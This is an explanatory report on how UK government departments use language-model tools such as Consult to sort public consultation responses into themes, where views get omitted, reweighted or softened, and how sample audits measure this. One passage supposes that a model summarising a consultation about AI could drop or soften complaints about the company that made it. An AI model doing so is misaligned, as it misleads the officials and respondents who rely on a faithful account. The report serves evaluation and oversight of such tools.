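# AI summaries of public consultation responses and what policymakers see of them

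## How governments read consultation responses, and why they now use AI

A public consultation is a government's formal invitation to comment on a proposal before it decides. Officials publish a paper with the plan and a list of questions, and for some weeks any person or organisation may send in a response, usually through an online form, sometimes by email or post. A call for evidence, which asks for information and experience, is one kind of consultation. Until recently, it was mostly civil servants and hired analysts who read the responses after the deadline and told the people in charge of the policy what was in them. Since 2025 the UK government has used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for part of this work. The models sort the answers by the points people make, and officials see how often each point came up.

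### Who responds

Some consultations are technical and attract a few specialists, while others attract tens of thousands of people. In both cases, people choose whether to respond. The Scottish Government, which publishes about 100 consultations a year, warns in its public guidance that people reply because the topic interests them, and that the results therefore cannot indicate how much support a proposal has. A consultation can show which views exist and why people hold them, but finding out how many people hold each view requires a representative survey.

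Campaigns can generate most of the responses to a consultation. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence. Of these, 1,769 came through the official form, by email or by post, and the other 48,345 came through four campaigns. The largest campaign was a joint survey by the campaigning group 38 Degrees and the charity Surfers Against Sewage. A raw count of the responses therefore reflects the size of the organisers' mailing lists as well as public anger about sewage.

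Campaigns shape the wording of responses as well as their number. Analysts for the Scottish Government found that many answers in the 5,811 responses to another consultation followed guidance from organisations on what to include and how to phrase it. Some respondents may not exist. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) cites a newspaper report of a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 consultation on vaping. According to that report, health officials had classed 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the plans.

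### Reading by hand

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Consult Evaluation*. A team first reads some of the answers to a question and notes the recurring points and reasons. Each one gets a short label, called a *theme*, and the themes together form the theme list for that question. The team then trains on the list so that everyone understands each theme in the same way. Next, they read all the answers and assign each one the themes that fit, which may be several or none. Researchers call this work *coding* and the people who do it coders. Finally, the team counts how often each theme appeared.

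It is harder for outsiders to see how responses then reach the minister. For *Better consultations, better evidence* (2017), Colson and Geeson interviewed eleven civil servants and one contractor for the UK's medicines regulator. Typically, one or more people in the policy team read every response and logged each one in a table, in two or three lines. Most officials leading a policy worked from a summary instead of the responses, and the same summary was used for both the advice to ministers and the government's published reply. A ten-page submission may therefore be cut to three lines in a table, then condensed again by someone else before it reaches the person making the decision.

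Officially, the reasons given in responses matter more than the number of responses. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*, the department calls the analysis of responses primarily qualitative. Colson and Geeson likewise concluded that one response with new evidence may have more impact than a hundred bare objections. When a campaign sends in the same text thousands of times, some teams read it once and record the number. But figures from a consultation can still become public. The UK government's *Growing up online* records that on 28 May 2026 the technology secretary quoted figures in a media interview from a consultation on children's online safety, and that the secretary's department then published a preliminary analysis.

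Human analysis already filters what people send in, starting with the questions. Murray Blackburn Mackenzie, a policy group that had itself submitted a response, criticised the Scottish Government's second consultation on changing the law on gender recognition in *Consulation on GRA reform* (2021). The first consultation had asked people whether they agreed or disagreed, but four of the five questions in the second asked only whether they had any comments. The published analysis didn't give an overall split between for and against for the 16,843 individuals who replied. The government said it had chosen a qualitative approach and that 17,000 responses were too many to sort in this way, although the analysts had done so for the organisations.

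Money was also a factor. The government first offered contractors up to £50,000 for an expected 20,000 to 50,000 responses, then cut the budget to between £22,000 and £27,000 once it knew that about 17,000 had arrived. The group still judged the contractor's account of the arguments comprehensive, but the balance of opinion among individuals was missing.

A theme list also filters responses, because somebody must decide how broad each label is. When the Independent Water Commission asked people for their top priority, 361 of those who chose "other" explained their answer, and 9% of the explanations fell under the theme "regulation and accountability". That label could cover both people who want the regulator abolished and people who want it to have more powers, and the percentage would not distinguish between them. Software helped draw up this list, but a human team faces the same choice.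 The Consultation Institute, which advises on consultation practice, warns that weak coding loses the changes people suggest to make a proposal acceptable, and that a figure such as "63% oppose" leaves leaders without the reasons for the opposition.

Coders also often disagree with each other. In an earlier evaluation that Makinson and colleagues cite, two reviewers assigned exactly the same themes to an answer only 62% of the time. Analysts who coded responses on home-education guidance for the Scottish Government acknowledged that coding reflects the analyst's voice as well as the respondent's, and urged care with any numbers drawn from it.

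Software is therefore best compared with human analysis as officials actually buy and do it, under deadline and with uneven coders, since nobody has ever offered ministers a perfect reading of 50,000 responses. However, different coders make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out in the totals. A single model that misreads one kind of answer may misread it every time, so a similar rate of disagreement can come with a larger error in the final counts.

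### The case for automation

Analysts were already using software on consultation responses before language models arrived in government. Alma Economics' *Public consultation analysis* describes how the contractor handled more than 15,600 responses on Scottish council tax. People drew up the first list of themes, and language-processing software then helped to assign them. Software can now do more of this work, and ministers are keener to let it.

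The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year, and analysing them takes officials around 75,000 days and costs £20 million in staffing, according to its May 2025 announcement, *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Makinson and colleagues, who work for the government, put the number of consultations at about 600, some with more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, the government's AI team, adds in *Consult* that analysis often relies on external consultants, costs up to £100,000 for one consultation and takes months.

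These figures are all the government's own estimates. They average 150 days and £40,000 for each of 500 consultations, which is believable for a large exercise but looks high for a technical one with a few dozen replies. It is unclear what the £20 million covers. Ministers described it as the cost of staffing, while the Incubator for AI uses it for the whole process, apparently including contractors. Actual costs may be hard to establish. When asked under freedom of information law what its own analyses cost, the Scottish Government replied that it could not give a figure for its core staff's time.

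Besides saving money, faster sorting could give staff more time to consider the responses. Colson and Geeson's interviewees complained that reading and logging took up the time they had for thinking about what people had told them, and that rushed replies were bland and recorded too few of the issues. The number of responses may also grow, because AI makes them easier to write. Chris Schmitz, a researcher interviewed in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), points to a British tool that already helps people object to planning applications. He thinks the harder problem is stopping people from gaming the process.

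The government's Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of engineers and data scientists, built a tool called Consult to analyse consultation responses. Consult proposes a list of themes from the answers, then assigns each answer to themes on the list. Officials can check both steps. The first live test was in February 2025, on a Scottish Government consultation about procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. The consultation received just over 2,000 responses, and officials checked the software's work on every one. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, concluded, "No one should be wasting time on something AI can do quicker and better". The same announcement included a plan to use Consult soon on major consultations without officials reviewing every response by hand.

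The showpiece was the water review, where Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240 and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Those figures leave out a good deal of human reading, because the commission's policy experts separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. In 2026 officials used Consult on the children's online safety consultation. The UK government's *SI1 Summary of evidence* contrasts this with the older practice of large teams spending months reading every response several times.

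Consult is still in limited use. In its notice *Consult* (2026), the UK government opened a waiting list on 22 July 2026, explaining that demand exceeded capacity and that full rollout across government would follow in 2027. *Innovation and prototyping*, part of the government's plan for digital services, gives the fullest official count of the tool's use, with 38 live consultations across 10 departments during the pilot. All central departments are due to get access from 2027, subject to further testing. The government credits the pilot with saving tens of thousands of hours and millions of pounds. At the average cost implied by its earlier figures, 38 consultations would cost about £1.5 million to analyse, so savings in the millions would mean that the pilot consultations were well above average size.

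### Three ways to lose a view

In an invented example, a health department consults on a trial of AI triage in hospitals, and one person writes: "Stop the trial. The system sent my mother home with sepsis and nobody could tell us why. If you go ahead anyway, let a nurse overrule it."

*Omission* means that a view in the responses is missing from what officials receive. For example, the theme list might include safety and unexplained decisions but not a nurse's power to overrule the system. The one practical proposal in the answer then disappears, however carefully the coder or the model applies the list.

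With *reweighting*, officials do see the view, but the report makes it look more or less common than it is in the responses. For example, 300 of 1,000 people might ask the department to stop the trial, but the report counts only 180 because the other 120 put it less bluntly than this person did. An error of that size could move the demand from first place to fourth in a ranked table.

*Softening* means stating a view in weaker or more balanced terms than respondents used. For example, a report might say "Respondents saw potential in the trial but stressed the need for safeguards" when they had flatly demanded that the trial stop. Checking the totals would not reveal this, since every number in the report could be right. Someone has to compare the summary with the answers to find it.

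People make all of these errors too, and did long before Consult. But a coder who has read 2,000 answers can sometimes tell that a summary sounds wrong, while officials who have read only the themes and a few examples have much less to check it against.

### When the consultation is about AI

Losing a respondent's view is a problem on any topic, but when the consultation is about AI, the supplier of the model may also have a stake in the answer. The Department for Transport's own tool for analysing consultations runs on Google's Gemini models, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. Google has no obvious interest in driving-test bookings, one of the subjects the department has used the tool for, but it would plainly have one in the regulation of chatbots.

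Governments are already consulting on AI itself. UK officials used Consult to analyse responses to the children's online safety consultation, which also covered AI chatbots (UK government, *Landmark consultation seeks views on major measures to protect children*). Canada's government used AI to assess responses on its national AI strategy. Geist (2026) reports in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 258* that this raised further doubts about an already criticised consultation.

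The British consultation on copyright and AI shows how much can depend on how a government reads the responses. It asked, among other things, on what terms companies may train models on other people's work, and drew a little over 11,500 responses, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress*. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted companies to need a licence in all cases, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). Three percent supported the government's preferred option, which would have let companies train on works unless the owners opted out. The government cautioned that the split partly reflected who had responded, as it would in any consultation.

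Those percentages needed no interpretation because respondents chose between set options. A model has to interpret the reasons they gave in their own words, and it could drop or soften a complaint about the company that made it. Even if nobody intended this, a general habit of even-handed phrasing would be enough to turn "they stole my books" into "some respondents raised concerns about remuneration". While British officials were still working through the responses, a government spokesperson told MLex, a regulatory news service, that officials might not use AI tools to process them because they felt it might not be appropriate.

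## How the software turns responses into themes, and where a view can be lost

Consult processes a consultation one question at a time. For each question, it sends the answers to a language model repeatedly, with a different instruction at each step, and each step uses the result of the previous one. The Incubator for AI has published the code as a package named ThemeFinder, and its official transparency record of May 2025 lists the steps in order. The code has changed since then, and some of the changes affect what officials read.

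In May 2025 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Incubator for AI ran in the government's own Microsoft cloud environment so that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could see the responses. The package doesn't make clear which model Consult uses now. *ThemeFinder*, the package's public description, still uses GPT-4o in its sample code but also lists models from Google, Anthropic and others as compatible. It advises users not to use the package for critical work yet.

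### One answer, step by step

Suppose 1,000 people answer the invented consultation on AI triage in hospitals. One of them writes: "I'm against this. It will miss people who are seriously ill. And it's a disgrace that my dad, who is deaf, would have to describe his chest pain to a machine that only takes speech." About 300 people object that the system will miss seriously ill patients, but only eight mention deaf patients.

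Before it processes any answers, the model adds background to the question, usually from a summary of the consultation's aims, because a question like "What do you think of this proposal?" means little by itself. The background also helps the model interpret the acronyms and legal terms in many responses. But the department normally writes that summary, and if the summary presents the trial purely as a way to cut waiting times, the model may treat a complaint about speech-only machines as off-topic in later steps.

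Next, the model labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The answer about the deaf father is easy to label, but "fine, as long as a nurse checks it" is not. The 2025 design used these labels to give officials an early count of support and opposition, and to batch the answers so that the model looked for themes among opponents and supporters separately.

The newer code skips the agreement step. According to a March 2026 copy of the package's *API reference*, the main function starts by generating themes and takes the answers in the order they arrive. But the public description of version 0.8.2 still lists the agreement step first.

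To generate themes, the model reads 50 answers at a time and lists the common topics in each batch, so a thousand answers make 20 batches. The objection about missed illness comes up around 15 times in a typical batch and will be on nearly every list. Each of the eight people who mention deaf patients will mostly be the only one in their batch to do so, and the model, which is looking for common topics, has to pick up a point that one person in 50 made. It may well do so, but nobody gets a warning if it doesn't. In the later mapping step, the code checks that every answer sent to the model has come back, but the generation step has no check that every point has reached the list.

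A human team could easily miss the eight too. Guidance in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) recommends drawing up the theme list from 100 to 200 responses. A random 100 of these 1,000 answers would contain none of the eight about 43% of the time. Consult at least passes every answer to the model.

If each batch produces ten themes, the software now has 200 labels, many of them near-duplicates. In the condensation step, the model takes up to 75 labels at a time and combines similar ones. If more than 30 remain, the software shuffles them and repeats the process until the list has 30 or fewer labels or stops shrinking, then makes one last pass. According to the documentation, this step has no artificial target, but the code sets a threshold of 30. If the list shrinks from 200 labels to 30, each remaining theme replaces six or seven of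 the originals on average.

Rare objections are most likely to be lost when the software merges similar points. "Deaf patients can't use speech-only triage" resembles "People without smartphones will be shut out" and "Older people will struggle with this", so the software could reasonably merge all three into "Accessibility and digital exclusion". That theme might cover 110 people. An official who reads it could decide to offer a telephone line, which would be no use to a deaf man with chest pain. His son's answer still counts towards the theme, but the official doesn't see the son's point, so this is an omission.

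The software can merge two labels only if they land in the same batch, and it shuffles the labels randomly, so two runs on the same answers can produce different lists.

Another function in ThemeFinder reduces the number of themes further, merging them towards a target of ten and, by default, returning only those that pass a "significance" threshold of 10%. The main function doesn't use it, and the documentation doesn't show whether Consult's own application does. If the threshold refers to a share of the answers, a point made by eight people in 1,000 could appear only as part of a broader theme.

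If the objection survives as a separate theme, the model then rewords the list of themes. In the 2025 design, this step is meant to remove language that takes a side, so "Speech-only triage discriminates against deaf people" would become something like "Access for deaf patients". This is useful because supporters and opponents often raise the same subject. A neutral label lets the software count them together, while the agreement labels record who was for or against.

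But "a disgrace" and the claim that the system shuts people out have gone, so the view has been softened before anyone starts writing the report. An official who sees only "Access for deaf patients" can't tell whether eight people demanded it or praised the trial for providing it. Without the agreement step, the official also can't tell whether people were for or against the proposal, unless the consultation included a tick-box question about support. According to the newer documentation, the rewording is meant to produce clear, standardised descriptions, which would not necessarily restore the force of an objection.

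Officials then review the list and sign it off. In the Scottish test, they received a short list and the longer list it was condensed from, with at first three example answers for each theme and later ten. They could merge, split, add or rename themes. An engineer made the changes, using Consult again to keep the wording neutral. When the Department for Work and Pensions consulted on disability benefits in 2025, officials chose from the long list, according to the Incubator for AI.

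Officials can recover a rare objection when they sign off the themes. Makinson and colleagues report that the Scottish officials split a theme about all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into one theme for each. A similar split would help here, but officials would first have to suspect what the merged theme contained. Of the 110 answers under "Accessibility and digital exclusion", eight are about deaf patients. Three examples picked at random would include none of the eight about 80% of the time, and ten would miss them all about 45% of the time. Examples chosen because they are typical would probably miss them more often.

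Once the list of themes is settled, the model goes through the answers again, 20 at a time, and assigns each one every theme that fits, or none. It correctly assigns "Risk of missing serious illness" to the answer about the deaf father, which should also get the accessibility theme. If the model omits the second theme, the mistake is easy to overlook because the answer already has one.

Another of the eight people writes only: "My sister is deaf. How is she supposed to talk to it?" If nothing on the list fits, the model may mark the answer as giving no reason. Something like this happened in Scotland, where Consult had two extra labels, "No Reason Given" and "Other", which was for reasons missing from the list. Consult hardly ever used "Other". It used "No Reason Given" 1,086 times, compared with 723 for the officials who checked its work. In about a third of the cases where officials added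 "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Officials sometimes used "Other" by mistake or for general negativity, so not all of these answers contained a lost reason, but Consult did record some people as giving no reason when they had given one that wasn't on the list. In the evaluation on the benefits consultation, Consult had neither label.

Finally, a dashboard shows how often each theme appeared and lets officials open the original answers. If the objection about deaf patients is still a separate theme, its eight mentions put it at or near the bottom of the table. If it was merged into another theme, it appears much higher but can't be recognised there.

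The low rank matters because officials use these tables to decide what to recommend. Makinson and colleagues call theme rankings "the key driver of policy recommendations". When the Incubator for AI tested whether Consult's errors changed the rankings in the benefits consultation, it left out every theme that covered fewer than 5% of the answers to a question, since a small change in a small count can move a theme several places. That is reasonable for comparing rankings, but it means the test could not have detected an error in a theme of this size, even though officially the reasons people give matter more than how many people give them.

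The newer code partly remedies this with a step called detail detection, which flags answers that contain specific examples, data or careful reasoning. A submission from a deaf people's charity with figures on emergency care could therefore reach an official even if its theme ranked low. The son's two sentences about his father might not be flagged.

### Why a gap in the theme list does more damage

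A mapping error affects one answer at a time. If the model misses a fifth of the 300 people who fear that triage will overlook serious illness, the dashboard shows 240, and the objection probably remains near the top. But if the theme itself is missing from the list, the dashboard shows none of them. The model may leave those 300 answers without a theme or assign them to the nearest themes, such as "Quality of care", and inflate those totals. Better mapping cannot fix this, because the model cannot assign answers to a theme that is not there.

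The Department for Transport measured how often its own tool missed themes that people had identified. Its analysts had the tool generate theme lists for 11 questions without access to the lists people had already drawn up. The tool found 124 of the 165 human themes, or 75%, ranging from 57% on the worst question to 85% on the best.

Another language model decided which themes matched, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes. About half of the tool's themes had no human counterpart. The department does not distinguish which of these people had overlooked, which they had considered too minor to list and which the tool had invented. Still, a quarter of the human themes would have been missing without a review of the tool's list. In live use, officials review the list against a random sample of responses.

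Errors in the theme list carry over into the mapping. The Department for Transport cites an earlier experiment by Francis and colleagues in which a model generated its own themes and then mapped answers to them. Its best F1 score against human coding was 0.45. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned themes that are right with the share of right themes that were found. The department's tool scored 0.75 when people supplied the themes. The two tests used different systems and partly different data, so the gap cannot all be due to the theme list, but a model that has missed a theme will get every answer that contains it at least partly wrong.

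Mapping scores can also be excellent when the list of themes is poor. If the software and the human coders work from the same list, and that list omits deaf patients, they can agree on every answer. The ranges that the transport department puts around its theme counts don't reveal omissions either, because a missing theme has no count. Those ranges come from resampling the analysed answers 1,000 times, which shows how much the counts would vary with a different but comparable set of respondents.

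The choice of model also affects the list. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four could tell support from opposition, with average accuracy of 93% to 96% on a sample that people had labelled. But when asked for the main argument of each comment, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced around 235 different labels on average, compared with 162 for Llama and 137 for Mistral. Two runs by different models shared on average only 3% of their combined labels, compared with 13% for runs by the same model with differently worded instructions. Some of the disagreement is only in wording, because "food access" and "access to food" counted as different labels.

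Najera and colleagues then gave the models a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts, and the deepest disagreements between the models disappeared. The researchers think the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, because the models could no longer produce the readings on which they had differed. If they are right, close agreement between software and officials after sign-off is weak evidence that the list was good. It would also mean that a department that changes the model behind its tool should check the theme lists again, even if the new model scores just as well on support and opposition.

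The transport department's tool partly protects against gaps by generating themes several times from the same answers, shuffled each time, and merging the results. It also searches separately for rare points that may matter for policy even though few people made them, which the department calls "golden insights". Across its live pilots, officials ended up with 480 main themes and 749 of these rare ones. An objection from eight people has a much better chance of surviving here than in a list condensed to 30 or fewer, but officials have more than twice as many themes to read as they would with the main themes alone. They can also drop the rare ones at review.

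### Sorting by similarity

Before settling on language models, Consult's builders tried BERTopic, a widely used program that finds topics by statistical clustering. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups texts whose numbers are similar and describes each group by its most characteristic words.

The builders rejected it because users often struggled to understand the topics it produced and could not easily influence them, for example by supplying their own list. Users also had no simple way to tell the program what the consultation was about. It was difficult to give one response several topics, which is a serious weakness for consultation work. The answer about triage would probably go into the large group about missed illness, along with its sentence about the deaf father.

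Clustering is still useful if people interpret and label the clusters. The Department of Health and Social Care used topic modelling on its consultation about smoking and youth vaping, but officials read representative quotes and wrote the theme labels themselves. The Department for Transport tested language models combined with older machine-learning methods and found that language models alone performed better.

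### Asking for a summary

The simplest design is to give a model all the responses and ask for a few paragraphs. A London council initially considered something close to this, according to *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, published by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI).

A good summary can preserve the link between related points in a response. "Stop the trial, but if you go ahead, let a nurse overrule it" is a demand with a fallback, which a summary can convey in one sentence. Theme mapping would record two separate points.

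A summary written this way is hard to check. If the model writes that "respondents raised concerns about safety and accessibility", no record connects that sentence to particular answers, so an official cannot count the people behind it or find those it leaves out. Language models can also perform worse on long inputs, according to research cited by the transport department. The department splits responses into batches and shuffles them, partly because a text's position can affect how a model treats it. Someone whose answer comes halfway through 50,000 others therefore has reason to prefer a design that goes back to each answer separately.

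### Tying every point to a quotation

A fourth design requires the model to copy out the words that support each point. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues built such a system (*Traceable by Design*, 2026) for the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on matters such as addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The call drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025. Most were short texts typed into a web form, and some had long PDFs attached. The system processed 4,322 of them and produced 15,368 topic annotations, with 20,951 supporting quotations. Each annotation records that a passage raises a particular topic.

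The software first converts the PDFs into text and splits them into paragraphs. It then sends each usable passage to a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano. The instructions list seven topics the Commission had already set out and allow the model to add new ones where none fits. The model must supply at least one exact quotation for every topic. Users of the public dashboard can go from a topic to the quotation, then to the paragraph and the full submission.

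Quotation works well against invention. When Bertaglia and colleagues compared the quotations with the source paragraphs, 99.1% matched, allowing for small differences in the text. Nearly 190 did not match, and the model may have made some of them up, but a program can find mismatches automatically. Quotation also limits softening, because an official can read the respondent's own words, such as "it's a disgrace". However, the instructions ask for the shortest quotation that clearly supports the topic, which may leave out the angriest words.

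A list limited to the Commission's seven topics would have missed about 11% of the annotations, including concerns about age verification, digital ownership and payment companies that refuse to process certain sales. The model gave these annotations 1,458 different labels, because it labelled each passage without access to the labels it had used for the same idea elsewhere. The researchers merged them into 224 using similarity measures and some manual review. Like the earlier condensation, this merging can lose rare points, but users can switch to the unmerged labels to see what was combined.

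Checking quotations does not uncover points that the model never extracted. For the triage answer, such a system might return one topic, patient safety, with the quotation "It will miss people who are seriously ill." The quotation is genuine and the link leads to the right answer. But an official could verify every quotation in the dashboard and not learn that anyone had mentioned deaf patients.

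The Digital Fairness Act system can lose views at several points. Before the model reads a PDF, a formula scores each paragraph, adding points for length and for the share of letters and subtracting them for digits. The system normally skips paragraphs that score below 0.5, although a fallback guarantees each document some coverage. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the formula handles tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements badly, and these are where an organisation may put its evidence and demands. Errors in converting the PDFs do more lasting damage. If the software reads across two columns instead of down them, no later instruction to the model can recover the argument.

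Of the passages that reached the model, 33.6% produced no topic. Many may have contained nothing to extract, since the model is instructed to ignore signatures, job titles and procedural text, and the researchers suspect that these rules contribute to the figure. But they have not yet systematically evaluated the quality of the extraction, so nobody knows how many of these passages made a real point that the model missed. The dashboard shows extracted topics for 4,187 submissions, which leaves more than 130 with none.

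The system records the paragraphs it skipped and displays each submission in full beside the topics extracted from it, so people can investigate whether views were lost. But someone still has to read a sample of those submissions from beginning to end, including the ones for which the dashboard shows nothing.

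## How a sample audit can detect missing or miscounted views

In a sample audit, people code some of the responses themselves and compare their themes with the software's. Reading 50,000 responses to check the software would use up all the time it saved. A few hundred answers are enough to estimate how well the software applies the common themes on its list. Finding views missing from the list takes a different kind of reading, and often a larger sample.

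### Which answers to check, and who should read them

An audit sample should be random, and every answer should have a known chance of selection. Officials can find errors by picking answers that look interesting, but they can't use those answers to estimate how common errors are. Each question also needs its own sample, because performance varies a lot between questions. When the Department for Transport tested its tool against human coding of 11 questions, F1 scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

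In blind coding, coders don't see which themes the software assigned. This takes longer than correcting the software's work, but it is a fairer test, because coders who see a plausible set of themes already ticked may leave it unchanged. The department tried both. Its tool's F1 score was 0.75 when compared with blind coding and 0.93 in live pilots, where researchers started from the tool's output and changed whatever they disagreed with. Similarly, the tool found 90% of the themes on lists that people made by editing the tool's lists, whereas it found the 75% already described on lists drawn up independently.

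Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion, may explain part of the difference. But the pilots mostly covered other questions, the reviewers knew the policy area, and the department upgraded its models along the way. An audit could measure anchoring directly if coders worked on a random half of the sample without seeing the software's output and corrected that output on the other half.

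Whether a tool codes answers as well as people do depends on which people it is compared with. For eight questions, the Department for Transport had three trained crowdworkers code each answer, and the tool agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with each other. But when two of the department's own researchers coded answers to another question, they agreed with each other more closely (0.77) than the tool agreed with them (0.60), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That second comparison covered only 50 answers, so it is weak evidence.

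Coders who helped write the theme list are a poor choice for an audit because they already share its assumptions. *From Voices to Validity* (Liu and Sun, 2023) cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a person and a GPT model drew up a list together. On the same scale, the model's agreement was 0.81 with a coder who had worked on the list and 0.47 with one who had not.

Two coders will disagree on some answers, and somebody has to decide who is right. With three coders, a majority vote can settle a disagreement, which is how the Department for Transport built most of its reference data. Alternatively, an adjudicator, usually someone more experienced, can read the disputed answers and decide. But two coders can also make the same mistake, and nobody would catch it if the adjudicator read only the answers they disagreed on.

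Chew and Williams (2026) propose a way round this in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Two coders label every answer in the sample, and an adjudicator reads a random part of it. Answers on which the coders disagree have a high chance of selection, and the rest have a lower chance. A statistical correction then uses the adjudicator's decisions to adjust for the coders' errors. In experiments with simulated data and comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, this method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the adjudicated answers alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative.

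In this method, the right answer is whatever the adjudicator would decide. For a government consultation, the adjudicator should therefore be someone outside the team that wrote the proposal, and should follow written rules for each theme.

Some errors come from the task itself. If the theme is "Safety", even careful readers will differ on whether "I wouldn't trust it with my kids" belongs there. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much of the error is of this kind. Two people who took no part in setting the reference answers follow exactly the same instructions as the model. Where they make the same mistakes as the model, the wording of the theme is probably at fault, and a better model would not help much.

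### Precision, recall and agreement

Suppose the software assigns themes A and B to an answer, and the coder assigns A, B and C. *Precision* is the share of the software's themes that the coder also assigned, which here is two out of two, or 1. *Recall* is the share of the coder's themes that the software found, which is two out of three, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower of the two:

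F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8

If the software had assigned A, B and C and the coder only A and B, F1 would also be 0.8. F1 is lowered equally by a view the software missed and a view it wrongly added, so an audit should always report precision and recall as well.

Makinson and colleagues calculate F1 for each answer and average the scores, so that long answers with many themes don't dominate the result. They leave out answers that neither the software nor the reviewer gave a theme, because F1 is undefined there. The Department for Transport scores those answers as 1, although this changed the result by at most one percentage point in its tests.

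A simpler measure is the share of yes-or-no decisions on which the software and the coder agree. If the list has 15 themes, each answer involves 15 decisions, and most are an easy "no", which inflates the score. The Department for Transport found that human coders agreed with each other on 92% of decisions across ten questions. When it gave equal weight to decisions about present and absent themes, the figure fell to 70%.

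*Cohen's kappa*, the measure behind the 0.77 and 0.60 above, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two coders would agree if each assigned the theme at random, but at their usual rate. For example, human coders might find a theme in 30 of 1,000 answers and the software in none. They agree on the other 970 answers, or 97%. But software that never assigns the theme would agree with the coders 97% of the time whichever 30 answers they picked, so the expected agreement is also 97% and kappa is 0.

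There is no settled threshold for a good kappa. The transport department's tool scored 0.71 in the blind tests, which is "substantial" agreement on one published scale and "moderate" on a stricter one. Kappa also tends to be low when a theme is rare, and it is based on the assumption that coders guess when unsure, which is unrealistic for professionals. The department therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

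All of these scores improve if the themes are vague enough. Liu and Sun had GPT-4 code interviews about schools in Washington State and compared the results with expert coding. The model matched the experts 78% of the time on specific themes and 96% of the time on broader ones. In the triage consultation, merging the objection about deaf patients into "Accessibility and digital exclusion" would raise the software's score, because the broader theme is easier to apply. Scores from two audits are only comparable if the theme lists are about equally detailed.

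### What a high average can hide

Suppose 1,000 answers about AI triage each contain two common themes, and 30 of them also ask for a nurse to be able to overrule the system. The software codes all the common themes correctly but always misses the request about nurses. Each of those 30 answers scores 0.8, as in the example above, and the other 970 score 1. The mean F1 is therefore (970 × 1 + 30 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.994, while recall for the request about nurses is zero.

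Kappa doesn't reveal the omission if the auditors calculate it across all themes at once. With 15 themes on the list, the software and the coders agree on 14,970 of 15,000 decisions, which gives a kappa of 0.99. The omission shows up only when the auditors calculate results separately for each theme.

This table shows what such results might look like for another invented set of 1,000 answers. "Added" counts the answers where coders found a theme that the software had missed, and "removed" counts those where the software had wrongly assigned the theme.

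| Theme | Software's count | Added | Removed | Coders' count | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of missing serious illness | 300 | 41 | 39 | 302 | 86% |
| Quality of care | 240 | 10 | 80 | 170 | 94% |
| Stop the trial | 180 | 126 | 6 | 300 | 58% |
| Access for deaf patients | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0% |

The count for missed illness is almost exactly right even though the software misclassified 80 answers, because the answers it wrongly added and the ones it wrongly left out nearly cancel out. That is good enough for a ranked table, but less good for an official who reads the answers under the theme, since 39 of them are about something else.

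Nearly all the errors for "Stop the trial" are missed responses. The software finds only 58% of the people who want this, and the demand ranks third when it should rank second, almost level with the top theme. One-sided errors like these usually have a fixable cause, such as a theme description that covers only people who use the word "stop". The software overcounts "Quality of care", which probably needs a narrower description.

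Ranks can mislead when themes have similar numbers of mentions. On one question in the Department for Transport's blind tests, two-thirds of the themes had nearly the same count, so small errors changed their order. The correlation between the tool's ranking and the human one was only 0.51, although the tool's coding was not much worse than average. Officials need the change in count as well as rank to tell whether a theme moved because the software missed many answers or because the themes were almost tied.

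Measuring accuracy for a single theme also takes more data than measuring the average across themes. A theme that appears in 3% of answers will come up about nine times in a random sample of 300. Even if the software finds all nine, its true recall for that theme could be as low as 72% at the usual 95% confidence level. To estimate recall for a rare theme more precisely, an auditor has to find more answers that contain it.

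### Finding themes that are not on the list

Coders who work from the software's list of themes are unlikely to notice what it leaves out. Makinson and colleagues gave reviewers an option for answers that fitted none of the themes, which is an easy way to detect large gaps. But a view held by one person in 200 would barely change how often reviewers use that option, and they may not use it when two themes already fit an answer.

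A better method is to have people read a random sample of answers without seeing the software's list of points. They write down every distinct point, including those made by only one respondent, with a quotation for each. Ideally two people do this separately, and someone else then compares their lists with the software's.

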